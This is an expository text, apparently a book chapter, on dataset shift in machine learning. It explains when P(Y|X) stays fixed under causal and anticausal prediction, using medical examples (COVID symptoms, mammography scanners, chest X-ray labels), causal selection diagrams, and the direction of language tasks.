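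The rule that P(Y|X) changes in anticausal prediction has exceptions. The simplest is when neither P(Y) nor P(X|Y) has changed, so the joint distribution is the same and there is no shift to correct. If the inputs have shifted but P(Y) is constant, P(X|Y) must have changed, and P(Y|X) will generally have changed too.

The other exception is when the labels never overlap in X, as in the earlier example of cat pictures. If an input rules out a label, that label's probability is 0, and the correction's multiplication by a ratio of prevalences leaves it at 0. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that methods for label shift are often preferable even then, because they work with a few labels rather than high-dimensional inputs.

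Real tasks can come close to this exception. Schölkopf and colleagues use handwriting as an example of anticausal prediction, since the intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7. Most handwritten digits are unmistakable, so P(Y|X) for them barely depends on how common each digit is. Whether people write more 1s than 7s matters only for a scrawl that could be either. Similarly, if the diagnostic test had a sensitivity and specificity of 99.99%, the chance of illness after a positive test would be 99.0% at a prevalence of 1% and 99.96% at 20%. The fixed-conditional assumption is thus less harmful in anticausal tasks that are nearly free of ambiguity than in those where the inputs leave real doubt, as symptoms usually do.

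(Selection on the inputs alone also leaves P(Y|X) fixed, but it changes P(X|Y).)

### When the mechanism changes too

Label shift is easy to correct because adjusting the predictor takes only one number per label. In medicine, P(X|Y) often changes as well. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes the possible shifts using the chain disease → anatomy → image. In prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common. In manifestation shift, the disease affects the patient's anatomy differently. In acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image, for example because of a new scanner. The last two change P(image | disease), so correcting for prevalence will not undo them.

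COVID-19 underwent a manifestation shift in England between the Delta and Omicron periods. In *Variant-specific symptoms of COVID-19*, Whitaker, Elliott and colleagues (2022) swabbed random samples totalling more than 1.5 million adults and asked about their symptoms. While Delta dominated, 0.7% of swabs were positive, and the odds of infection were 73.4 times as high among people who had a lost or changed sense of smell as among others. In the Omicron period, 4.4% of swabs were positive, and the odds ratio for BA.1, the first Omicron variant, was 12.9.

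Prevalence alone can't explain this drop, because an odds ratio depends only on P(X|Y). The diagnostic test's odds ratio is (0.90/0.10)/(0.05/0.95) = 171, whether 1% or 20% of people are ill. The published ratios are adjusted for age, sex and vaccination, and they also fell in a further analysis that accounted for prevalence and background symptoms.

A falling odds ratio could still mean that more uninfected people had lost their sense of smell. Vihta, Pouwels and colleagues (2022), in *Omicron-Associated Changes in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Symptoms*, used another large survey to look at the two groups separately. Among infected people with symptoms, the share reporting loss of smell fell from 45% in mid-October 2021 to 13% in early January 2022. Among people with symptoms who tested negative, it remained very rare throughout. The change was therefore in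 the infected group. (In the Serbian influenza data it was among patients without influenza that fever became more common, so either half of P(X|Y) can change.)

A rough calculation from the two surveys shows how far off the prior correction could be. Because prevalence rose from 0.7% to 4.4%, the correction would multiply the odds of infection, given loss of smell, by about 6.5. But if infected people lost their sense of smell only 13/45 as often as before, and the rate among uninfected people did not change, the right factor was about 1.9.

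One explanation for the failure is that the label "infected" is too coarse. Delta and Omicron are different causes with different effects, and Vihta and colleagues found that these differences were broadly similar regardless of vaccination status, and in both first infections and reinfections. If the label had recorded the variant, much of the change might have been an ordinary label shift from Delta to Omicron. This would be of little use to a model trained before Omicron existed, because its training data could not have included any Omicron cases.

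Differences in disease severity create the same difficulty, even without a new variant. Butler and colleagues note that hospital patients are typically sicker than those who see a general practitioner, so a model developed in a hospital may be miscalibrated in primary care. If a disease is easier to detect once it is advanced, moving the model to primary care changes both its sensitivity and the prevalence. According to the primer on medical statistics, sensitivity and specificity can vary with prevalence in practice.

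### The same symptom from a new scanner

Changes in equipment can look like changes in prevalence. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's system for reading mammograms on records from five British screening services. The system flagged 6.3% of women for further examination when they were scanned on one manufacturer's older machine, and 10.9% on the same manufacturer's newer machine. Different women were scanned on each machine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scanner's effect. But only 1.7% of all the women had a cancer within the follow-up period, so it would be surprising if a difference in cancer rates alone caused a jump that large.

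The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 London sites in 2023, with a threshold based on data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks they set a stricter threshold. The system still ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before, so the problem was mostly where the threshold fell on the scale of scores.

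Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found the same pattern with a different mammography model and proposed a correction that needs no labels. It maps the scores from a new scanner onto the distribution of scores from the old one, so that the old threshold again flags the same share of images. On one unfamiliar scanner, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), a common summary of a test's accuracy, from 0.295 to 0.651. On two others the index hardly changed, although the mapping largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

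This repair works for a change of scanner but is the opposite of what label shift requires. It assumes the scores should have the same distribution as before, which is reasonable only if the disease is about as common as before. That was roughly true in the mammography data, where cancer appeared in 2.5% of images from the reference scanner and 1.8% to 1.9% of images from the others.

Suppose instead that someone blamed new equipment for the rise in positive tests from 5.85% to 22% in the earlier example, and tightened the threshold until 5.85% were positive again. Only 585 of every 10,000 people would then test positive, so the test would miss at least 1,415 of the 2,000 who are ill. An increase in positives is a reason to raise the probability of illness if prevalence has changed, but to discount the extra positives if the scanner has changed. The increase alone does not show which has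 changed.

### One classifier for every domain

Another strategy is to train on several domains and keep only relationships that hold in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features of the inputs on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. The usual version adds a penalty to the training loss for each domain, equal to the squared gradient of that domain's loss with respect to a factor that multiplies the model's outputs. The penalty is large when rescaling the outputs would noticeably improve the fit in that domain.

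In anticausal prediction under label shift, this goal conflicts with Bayes' rule. If one training domain has a prevalence of 1% and another 20%, the optimal prediction after a positive test is 15.4% in the first and 81.8% in the second, so no single classifier can be optimal in both. Discarding the test result doesn't help, because the best prediction without it is the prevalence, which also differs between the domains.

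The problem extends to any representation. The odds of a label given the features equal a likelihood ratio, which label shift leaves alone, times the prior odds, which it changes. The product can agree across domains only if the features settle the label completely. (A shared yes-or-no decision may survive a small change in prevalence, provided that the probabilities stay on the same side of the threshold.)

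*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) proves a related result about methods for matching the joint distribution of features and labels across domains. Under label shift, no transformation of the inputs can produce this match, even if the resulting features identify the label perfectly, because the label proportions differ between domains.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, examined invariant risk minimisation on text. One of their tasks, which they class as anticausal, was to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. In one experiment they added a misleading clue by inserting the word "pine" or "ash" throughout each description. The word matched the genre 70% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in the test data it always pointed to the wrong genre. Ordinary training reached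 14.7% accuracy on the test data, while invariant risk minimisation reached 72.8%. Invariant risk minimisation also did better in all eight other combinations of dataset and misleading clue.

Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately kept the two genres equally common in every domain, so these results do not show that the method works under label shift. They derive the conflict with label shift in an appendix but do not measure how much it would reduce accuracy. Their balanced design also suggests a partial remedy. Because training domains have labels, a developer can weight the cases so that every domain has the same label proportions, then correct the predictions for the target's prevalence. In the test example, giving ill and healthy people equal total weight makes the optimal predicted probability of illness after a positive test 94.7% in both domains.

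Balancing works only for features whose P(X|Y) is the same in every domain. If one domain came from the Delta period and another from the Omicron period, loss of smell would predict infection to different degrees even if half the people in each were infected. Invariant risk minimisation would tend to suppress this feature as unstable, although people who had lost their sense of smell still had about 13 times the odds of infection under BA.1.

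## A graph rule for when the conditional stays fixed

In the medical examples, P(Y|X) changed because an illness became more common, a new variant caused different symptoms, or a new scanner produced different images. We can represent any of these differences by adding one variable to the causal graph, then use a simple rule to determine whether P(Y|X) stays fixed.

The extra variable, the domain variable E, marks which population a case comes from, for example E = 0 for the source and E = 1 for the target. (This is not the effect E in the earlier model of a cause and its effect.) An arrow from E to another variable means that the process producing that variable, or the distribution of its unrecorded influences, may differ between populations. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use this rule and call a graph with such arrows a selection diagram.

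The assumptions are in the missing arrows. If we draw no arrow from E to blood pressure, we assume that blood pressure arises in the same way in both populations. If we were unwilling to assume anything, we would have to draw an arrow from E to every variable, and could then transfer nothing from one population to the other.

### Open and blocked paths

The rule is that P(Y|X) is the same in all domains if X blocks every path between E and Y. A path is any series of arrows that connects two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that have the same value of it. Its effect depends on the kind of path:

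- **Chain** (A → B → C): conditioning on B blocks the path, as cancer status does between smoking and weight loss.
- **Fork** (A ← B → C): conditioning on B blocks the path. Low air pressure moves a barometer and brings storms, but among days with the same air pressure, the barometer doesn't help to predict storms.
- **Collider** (A → B ← C): the path is blocked unless one conditions on B or on something that B influences. Looking only at a clinic's patients, for example, linked two unrelated illnesses.

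On a longer path, one blocked point is enough to block the whole path.

If X blocks every path between E and Y, then Y is independent of E given X, so P(Y | X, E = 0) = P(Y | X, E = 1), which is the fixed-conditional assumption. The rule works for any set of inputs. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues use it in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* to look for sets that can safely be used to predict Y in a new domain.

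If a path is open, P(Y|X) can change, but it doesn't have to. Magliacane and colleagues assume "faithfulness", which rules out exact coincidences in which an open path carries no dependence. Unmistakable handwriting violates faithfulness, because P(Y|X) stays the same even if some digits become more common.

### How populations can differ

The table applies the rule to nine differences between populations. U is an unrecorded variable. In the last three rows, E marks whether a case entered the sample, so the arrows point into E.

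| What differs | Graph | Connection between E and Y, given X | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common each cause is | E → X → Y | Blocked by X | Fixed |
| The mechanism that produces the label | X → Y ← E | Direct arrow | Not fixed |
| How common each label is | E → Y → X | Direct arrow | Not fixed |
| How the label produces the inputs | Y → X ← E | Opened by conditioning on X | Not fixed |
| The distribution of a hidden common cause | E → U, with X ← U → Y | Open through U | Not fixed |
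| The distribution of an unrecorded cause of Y alone | E → U → Y ← X | Open through U | Not fixed |
| Selection by X only | X → E, with X → Y or Y → X | Blocked by X | Fixed |
| Selection by Y | Y → E | Direct arrow | Not fixed |
| Selection by a common effect, A | X → A ← Y, with A → E | Open through A | Not fixed |

The graph Y → X ← E is the least obvious of these, because E does not influence the label. Suppose X is fever, Y is influenza, and a second virus that causes fever is common in the target but not in the source. Influenza is equally common in both, but a fever is weaker evidence of it in the target, because the second virus causes many of the fevers there. Knowing where someone with a fever lives therefore helps to predict whether they have influenza.

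Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* lists six cases, which correspond closely to these graphs. "Simple covariate shift" is E → X → Y, and "prior probability shift" is E → Y → X. "Sample selection bias" covers selection in general, and "imbalanced data" is deliberate selection by the label. In "source component shift", the data come from a mixture of sources whose proportions change. A data point's source is a hidden common cause if it affects both the inputs and the label.

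Storkey's remaining case, "domain shift", is a change in how the inputs are measured. Suppose that high blood pressure causes strokes and that a hospital's new cuffs read ten points too high. Predicting strokes from the recorded reading is not causal prediction, although it looks like it, because the reading is an effect of the true pressure. The graph is E → reading ← true pressure → stroke. Conditioning on the reading opens the path from E to stroke, so P(stroke | reading) changes even though the effect of true pressure on stroke risk does not. The two hospitals with different sepsis monitors had the same problem.

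### Hidden common causes

Suppose that X is heavy coffee drinking, Y is insomnia, and U is night work, which nobody recorded. With invented numbers, 80% of night workers and 20% of other people drink a lot of coffee:

P(X = 1 | U = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 | U = 0) = 0.2

Coffee and night work both raise the risk of insomnia:

P(Y = 1 | X, U) = 0.1 + 0.2X + 0.5U

In the source, half of the people work nights, so P(X = 1) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. Of the heavy coffee drinkers, 0.40/0.50 = 80% work nights. Their risk of insomnia is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.70.

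In the target, only one person in ten works nights, so P(X = 1) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Night workers make up 0.08/0.26 = 31% of the heavy coffee drinkers, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) falls from 0.70 to about 0.45, although coffee still adds 20 percentage points to anyone's risk and night work still adds 50.

Methods for covariate shift and label shift both fail here. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) points out that a shift in a hidden common cause can change P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) together. In the coffee example, P(Y = 1) falls from 0.45 to 0.20, and P(X = 1 | Y = 1) falls from 0.78 to 0.58. Importance weighting by coffee drinking would estimate the target's insomnia rate at 0.33 instead of the true 0.20.

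A hidden common cause of X and Y can make P(Y|X) change even if the cause's own distribution stays the same. Suppose half of the people in each population work nights, but coffee drinking in the target no longer depends on night work, so half of the night workers and half of the others drink a lot. Then P(X = 1) is still 0.50 and P(Y = 1) is still 0.45, but P(Y = 1 | X = 1) falls from 0.70 to 0.55, because heavy coffee drinkers are no longer mostly night workers. E has an arrow only into X, but conditioning on X opens the path E → X ← U → Y. The claim that P(Y|X) stays fixed when only the causes shift therefore requires that X and Y have no hidden common cause.

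Pooling data from many domains doesn't necessarily help. Reddy and colleagues simulated domains that differed in the average value of a hidden common cause. Y increased with X within each domain, but a straight line fitted to the pooled data sloped downwards. Invariant risk minimisation and two other methods designed for new domains behaved similarly.

If the source data record U, we can instead average the risk over the source's distribution of U. This gives 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55, the rate of insomnia if everyone had to drink a lot of coffee. This interventional probability, written P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), doesn't depend on why people drink coffee. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) calls this approach "graph surgery" and distinguishes it from "graph pruning", which drops inputs until an ordinary conditional is stable. Pruning here would mean ignoring coffee and predicting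 0.45 for everyone. According to *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019), stable distributions form a hierarchy, and those at higher levels disable the unstable arrows more precisely.

In this example, the interventional probability matches the target's conditional only because coffee and night work are unrelated in the target. If they were still related but less strongly than in the source, a prediction of 0.55 would be stable but not quite right. It would also be wrong if the share of night workers changed.

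### Missing and indirect causes

Unrecorded causes can make P(Y|X) change even if they have no connection with X. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, split the causes of Y into recorded ones, X, and missing ones, U. In domain e,

Pₑ(Y|X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) Pₑ(u|X), summed over all values u

The mechanism P(Y | X, u) is the same in every domain, but Pₑ(u | X) may differ between domains. Recording every cause of Y would remove this problem. The noise N in the earlier causal model, which stood for genes, diet and luck, is an unrecorded cause like u.

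Zuo and Wang illustrate this with a linear model. Let Y = A + B + noise, where A and B are independent and only A is recorded. If B averages μ in some domain, the best prediction from A there is A + μ. A predictor fitted in a domain where μ = 0 is therefore wrong by μ on average in this one, even though A is a cause of Y and the two have no common cause. P(Y|A) stays fixed if the domains differ only in the distribution of A.

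A non-causal input can reduce this error. Zuo and Wang add a variable that reflects both causes, Q = B − A + noise. When all variances are 1, the best prediction from A and Q is (3A + Q + μ)/2, so a predictor fitted where μ = 0 is wrong by only μ/2. The conditional given A and Q still changes with μ, but less than the conditional given A alone.

The opposite can happen if Q becomes unreliable, which changes P(Y|A, Q) but leaves P(Y|A) fixed. A predictor that uses A alone has a mean squared error of 2, and one that uses both inputs has an error of 1.5. Extra noise in Q with variance v raises the second error to 1.5 + v/4, so the predictor that uses A alone is more accurate once v exceeds 2.

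Indirect causes have a different weakness, because a change in environment can alter how they affect the outcome. Suppose that age affects the risk of stroke only through blood pressure, and that 10% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke, compared with 2% of others. If 60% of old people have high blood pressure, their risk is 6.8%. If a new drug reduces that share to 30%, their risk falls to 4.4%. The drug changes P(stroke | age) but not P(stroke | blood pressure). E has an arrow into blood pressure, which lies between age and stroke, so conditioning on age leaves the path from E to stroke open.

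*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of these results. If the mechanism of one variable changes and the label's mechanism does not, P(Y | all direct causes of Y) stays fixed, but P(Y | an earlier cause) may change, as it did for age. If a hidden common cause shifts, P(Y|X) may change, but the distribution of Y after an intervention on X stays the same for a given value of the common cause. The paper also shows that a change in the label's mechanism does not change P(X) if no input is an effect of the label.

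Their summary table oversimplifies by pairing covariate shift with changes in variables that have no causes in the graph ("exogenous drift"), and Y|X shift with every other kind of change. If the label has no causes in the graph, a change in its distribution is exogenous, but this label shift usually alters P(Y|X). Conversely, a drug that changes blood pressure alters an internal mechanism, but the conditional stays fixed for a model that predicts strokes from blood pressure.

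Their simulations also show that the two can easily look alike. Barboza and colleagues estimated P(Y|X) by fitting a logistic regression to successive stretches of simulated data. The estimate changed under exogenous drift, even though the causal relationships did not. One likely reason is that they assigned labels by the nearest of several prototypes, which can produce boundaries that logistic regression cannot represent. When the inputs shift, the best approximation shifts too, as it did for the straight line fitted to a curve.

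### Selecting cases by their inputs

P(X) can change because something alters how X arises, or because someone selects cases according to X. The two kinds of change have different consequences in anticausal prediction.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have influenza. Of those 100, 80 have a fever, as do 90 of the other 900 patients. A researcher could create a new dataset by keeping everyone with a fever and one in eight of the rest. Alternatively, a second virus could raise the rate of fever among patients without influenza from 10% to 60%.

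| | Original patients | Selected by fever | After the second virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever | 17% | 62% | 62% |
| Chance of influenza, given a fever | 47% | 47% | 13% |
| Chance of influenza, given no fever | 2% | 2% | 5% |

The inputs shift by the same amount in both cases. Selection does not change P(Y|X) because the researcher keeps or drops patients without regard to whether they have influenza, so each group's mix of ill and healthy people stays the same on average. Importance weighting is correct for the selected sample but not after the second virus.

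Selection by X adds the arrow X → E to the graph. Every path from Y to E then passes through X and leaves it along an outgoing arrow, so conditioning on X blocks the path. This holds whether the inputs cause the label, are caused by it, or share a hidden common cause with it. By contrast, von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019) note in *Semi-Generative Modelling* that if an outside change alters the inputs themselves, covariate shift implicitly requires all of those inputs to be causes of the label.

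Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that the population's P(Y|X) can be recovered from a selected sample alone if and only if the graph makes selection independent of Y given X. One of their examples is a study of a training programme's effect on earnings, in which people with higher incomes report them more readily. Suppose 80% of high earners and 20% of low earners respond, and half of each training group are high earners. Then 80% of the respondents in each group are high earners. A population in which 80% of each group are high earners and everyone is equally likely to respond would produce the same data, so collecting more responses cannot distinguish the two.

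Selection can also cause trouble without depending on Y or on any of its effects. Suppose that a study recruits people by age, that age affects how much they exercise, and that an unrecorded concern for health affects both exercise and illness. The graph is

E ← age → exercise ← concern for health → illness

Conditioning on exercise opens the path, because people who exercise a lot at an age when few others do are probably more concerned about their health. The relation between exercise and illness in the sample may therefore differ from that in the population. Adding age to the inputs blocks the path again. If the model must predict from exercise alone, Bareinboim and colleagues give a formula that combines age-specific risks from the sample with the population's distribution of age at each level of exercise:

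P(illness | exercise) = Σ P(illness | exercise, age, in sample) P(age | exercise)

where the sum runs over all ages. Census-style data can supply the last term without any information about illness.

The term "selection diagram" is confusing here because Pearl and Bareinboim use it for differences that arise in nature, with arrows pointing out of E, and explicitly set aside differences created by sampling. Magliacane and colleagues likewise assume that no recorded variable influences E, which excludes selection based on X or Y.

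### Inputs that mix causes and effects

Many predictors use both causes and effects of the label, such as risk factors and symptoms. If populations differ only in their risk factors, the graph is E → causes → Y → effects. Conditioning on the causes blocks the path from E to Y, and adding the effects doesn't reopen it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues derive the same result from Bayes' rule:

P(y | causes, effects) = P(y | causes) P(effects | y) / Σ P(y′ | causes) P(effects | y′)

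where the sum runs over all labels y′. Both factors describe mechanisms that are the same in every domain. If the causes also influence the effects directly, P(effects | y, causes) replaces P(effects | y), and the result still holds.

For example, suppose that a disease affects 20% of people with a risk factor and 2% of others, and that 50% of the ill and 10% of the healthy have a symptom. A person with both the risk factor and the symptom has a 56% chance of being ill, however common the risk factor is. But the chance of illness given the symptom alone is 38% if half of the population has the risk factor and 16% if a tenth has it. The conditional is no longer fixed when the risk factor is left out, because a change in how common the risk factor is then acts as a change in the disease's prevalence.

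This also simplifies importance weighting. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that the weights need only depend on the causes, because P(effects | causes) is the same in both populations. A researcher whose data include two risk factors (causes) and 50 symptoms (effects) can therefore estimate a density ratio in two dimensions instead of 52.

The result fails if E also has an arrow into the effects. If some unrelated condition raises the rate of the symptom among healthy people from 10% to 30%, the chance of illness for someone with both the risk factor and the symptom falls from 56% to 29%. Removing the symptom from the model would restore a fixed conditional but discard useful information.

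Magliacane and colleagues illustrate this choice with measurements of mice before and after exposure to a drug. The drug changes a cause and an effect of the variable they want to predict, but not that variable's mechanism. In the source data, the effect is the better predictor, so an ordinary method for choosing inputs would select it. Only the model that uses the cause alone has a fixed conditional. They call the error from a changed conditional "transfer bias" and the error from leaving out useful inputs "incomplete information bias". Transfer bias can be arbitrarily large, but a model without it can still be less accurate than a model with it if it leaves out too many useful inputs.

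They also state that a predictor has the same expected squared error in both populations whenever its inputs block every path from E to Y. This claim needs a further condition, such as Y having the same variance at every value of the inputs, because the average error can change even when the conditional stays fixed.

### What causal direction leaves open

Predicting an effect from its cause is neither sufficient nor necessary for a fixed conditional. Coffee causes insomnia in the earlier example, but P(insomnia | coffee) changes with the share of night workers. Influenza causes fever, but P(influenza | fever) stays the same when a researcher selects patients by fever.

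In causal prediction, where the inputs cause the label, an outside change E in the inputs leaves P(Y|X) fixed as long as E affects Y only through the inputs and the inputs share no hidden common cause with the label. When all the inputs are effects of the label, no similar assumptions keep P(Y|X) fixed, because an outside change must alter either the label or how the inputs arise from it.

Magliacane and colleagues acknowledge that the absence of a direct arrow from E to Y is a strong assumption, though it becomes more plausible as more of the relevant variables are recorded. They consider it reasonable in experiments that disable a single gene, because disabling a gene should directly affect only that gene's activity. A researcher predicting another gene's activity can then assume that the mechanism behind that activity is unchanged. Differences between two hospitals or two cities are rarely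 so targeted.

We may not be able to tell from the recorded variables where E's arrows belong. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles of a treatment whose effect depends on age, where language skills were recorded but age was not. Language skills differ in New York, either because New Yorkers are older or because they are the same age but learned the language earlier. In either case, people with the same language skills differ in age between the cities, so the effect of treatment at a given skill level can differ too. The average effect in Los Angeles applies to New York unchanged if only the age of learning differs, but it may not if New Yorkers are older. The distribution of treatment, outcome and language skills is compatible with both explanations, so choosing between them requires outside knowledge about the two cities.

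## Which way real prediction tasks run

To place the arrows in a graph of a real task, one has to know how people collected the data, mainly what process produced the recorded label and what process produced the recorded input.

Two rules of thumb help tell cause from effect. For images, *Causality matters in medical imaging* suggests imagining that someone edited the picture before anyone labelled it. If the edit could have changed the label, the image is a cause of the label. For text, Jin and colleagues ask whether the input or the label came first. The earlier one is usually the cause, as long as whoever produced the later one worked from it.

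Both rules apply to the label in the dataset, which may differ from the fact it stands for. A column headed "cancer" could contain biopsy results, radiologists' opinions or billing codes, and each comes from a different process.

### Intended digits and annotated digits

Handwritten digits are a standard example of anticausal prediction. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, describe the cause as the brain state of a writer who intends to write a particular digit. Nerve signals and hand movements then produce the image. The label "7" covers many such states, some of which lead to a 7 with a dash through it and others to a 7 without one.

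A dataset contains intentions only if someone recorded them. If a researcher asks people to write a 7 and files the results under "7", the label comes before the image. If an annotator looks at finished images and types what they see, the label is an effect of the image. Both accounts can be true of the same digit:

intended digit → image → annotator's label

The dispute over whether digit recognition is causal or anticausal is therefore largely about which variable to call Y, and the choice affects whether P(Y|X) stays fixed. Suppose 2% of attempts to write a 1 and 6% of attempts to write a 7 produce the same scrawl. Then 75% of these scrawls are 7s if people write the two digits equally often, but 25% are 7s if people write nine times as many 1s as 7s.

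An annotator who labels by shape will call the scrawl a "7" in both populations, so P(annotator's label | image) stays the same while P(intended digit | image) falls from 75% to 25%. A model trained on the annotator's labels would still agree with the annotator about these scrawls, although most of them are now intended as 1s. A post office needs to know which digit the writer meant, and testing the model against the annotator's labels would not reveal these errors.

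P(annotator's label | image) stays fixed only if annotators work from the image alone, and the annotators and their instructions stay the same. An annotator who knows that a batch consists mostly of 1s may read an unclear digit as a 1, and the label then depends on how common each digit is. If annotators are told to start marking doubtful digits "illegible", P(annotator's label | image) changes even though people write as before, whereas labels that record the writer's intention would not change.

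Medical images have the same two kinds of label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* considers magnified photographs of skin lesions. Predicting a biopsy result is anticausal, because the biopsy is a close proxy for the cancer that gives the lesion its appearance. But predicting a dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" is causal, because the dermatologist judges the lesion by its appearance.

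Doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them, so datasets with biopsy labels are also selected samples. If doctors choose lesions by appearance alone, the selection leaves P(Y|X) fixed, but few harmless-looking lesions enter the dataset. If they also consider family history, the selection can change P(Y|X) too.

When radiologists outline brain tumours on scans, the outline is an effect of the scan. A model trained on these outlines learns to imitate the radiologists, who may not have found the tumour's true edge. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. The report depends on the image, but the radiologist may also have seen a blood test. The illness then influences the report through the blood test as well as the image, so P(report | image) can change when the illness becomes more common.

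### When institutions label the same image differently

*Causality matters in medical imaging* uses the term "annotation shift" for cases where the same image would tend to receive different labels in different places. This may happen because sites use different grading scales or annotation policies, or because trainees at one site do work that senior radiologists do at another. No general method can correct for such a change without assumptions about its cause, and the remedy may be to relabel some of the data. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) considers such changes relatively uncommon in outlining tasks, but notes that they may arise when institutions use different annotation protocols or define the target structure differently.

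It can be hard to tell a change in labelling from a change in disease. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy, hazy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. Doctors had a new category, but the pattern's likely cause had also changed because the disease itself was new.

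Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, argue that shifts in the inputs dominate in computer vision because high-quality human labels are consistent across images, whereas Y|X shifts are common in tables because important variables are missing. Their experiments use only census tables, and they rely on citations for the claim about images. That claim is plausible for photographs of cats and dogs, since the picture shows everything an annotator needs and almost any annotator would give the same answer. It is less plausible when experts disagree about what a picture shows.

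Chest X-rays are a measured counterexample. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks on four of the largest public collections, with more than 200,000 X-rays in all, and tested them on other collections. The collections came from different institutions and were labelled by different clinicians or programs. Cohen and colleagues matched 18 findings with similar names across the collections.

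The networks transferred well for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, but badly for some other conditions. For "infiltration", the predictions were inverted between two of the collections, so images that should have scored high tended to score low. Networks trained elsewhere also did poorly on pneumonia in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), although they did well on it in other collections.

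More direct evidence comes from NIH images that other groups relabelled. Cohen and colleagues measured agreement with the original labels by the F1 score, which is 100% when two sets of labels identify the same positive cases. For pneumonia, the score was as low as 10%. Two labellers would get that score if each found pneumonia in 100 images but only ten images were on both lists. Within one relabelling project, three raters were not unanimous about airspace opacity in 10% of images and about nodules or masses in 6%. Differences in patients or equipment cannot explain these disagreements, because the images were the same.

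The pattern of good and bad transfer is weaker evidence. More than half of the findings transferred well while the rest gave very variable results, and Cohen and colleagues argue that one would not expect this if only the images had shifted. But some findings may need sharper images than others, so a new scanner could also affect them unevenly. Pooch, Ballester and Barros (2019), in *Can we trust deep learning based diagnosis?*, had already found drastic drops in performance between four large chest X-ray collections, and emphasised differences in equipment and settings. Both explanations are probably partly right, because institutions differ in their patients and machines, which shifts P(X), and in how they label, which shifts P(Y|X).

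Pooling the data did not solve the problem. A network trained on all the collections outperformed almost all the others, but Cohen and colleagues attribute this to its training data including images from the same collection as the test images. They recommend presenting a prediction as, for example, "NIH pneumonia" rather than "pneumonia". They also advise against retraining a model on a hospital's own labels, because the model may learn only local labelling habits. Retraining does make sense if the model is meant to predict what local radiologists will write, but a model meant to detect pneumonia needs labels that do not depend on their habits.

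### Language tasks

Jin and colleagues sorted common language tasks by how people usually collect the data. The table gives some of their examples.

| Task | What came first | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising an article | The article | Causal |
| Marking the grammar of a sentence | The sentence | Causal |
| Inferring an author's attributes from a text | The attributes | Anticausal |
| Inferring a reviewer's sentiment from a review | The sentiment | Anticausal |
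| Answering questions that annotators wrote to fit a chosen passage | The answer | Anticausal |
| Answering questions that people typed into a search engine | The question | Causal |
| Recognising an intention that the writer stated beforehand | The intention | Anticausal |
| Recognising an intention that other people inferred from the text | The text | Causal |

Question answering and intent recognition each appear twice because the name of a task does not determine its direction. Developers often combine question-answering datasets without regard to direction. A collection of English and Spanish sentence pairs also usually mixes directions, with some pairs translated from English and others from Spanish, so a system that translates into Spanish learns from both causal and anticausal examples. Jin and colleagues separated the two using records of European Parliament speeches, treating the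 text in the speaker's native language as the original.

The differences described earlier in how much unlabelled data and target labels helped depend on this sorting of tasks into causal and anticausal. Jin and colleagues warn against applying their categories to a dataset without checking how it arose. They also suggest inferring the direction of an undocumented dataset from how much each kind of data helps. This inference assumes that mechanisms are independent, so datasets sorted this way could not also be evidence for that principle.

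A simpler solution is to record the direction. Jin and colleagues advise people who collect language data to use only one direction and state which it is, or to label the direction of each example. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) repeats this advice.

Later work has questioned the direction of sentiment analysis. *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways a review can get its star rating. A customer may choose a rating and then write a review to justify it, which makes predicting the rating anticausal. The customer may instead describe the experience first, weigh the good and bad points, and then settle on a rating, or someone else may read the review and guess the rating. Prediction is causal in both of these cases.

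In *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to tell from the text whether the rating or the review came first. They scored the sentiment of every sentence from 1 to 5. If the rating was close to the average of all the sentences, they inferred that the customer had considered everything and rated last. If it was closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the final one, they inferred that the rating came first. They relied on the peak-end rule, a finding from psychology that quick judgements of an experience depend heavily on its most intense moment and its end.

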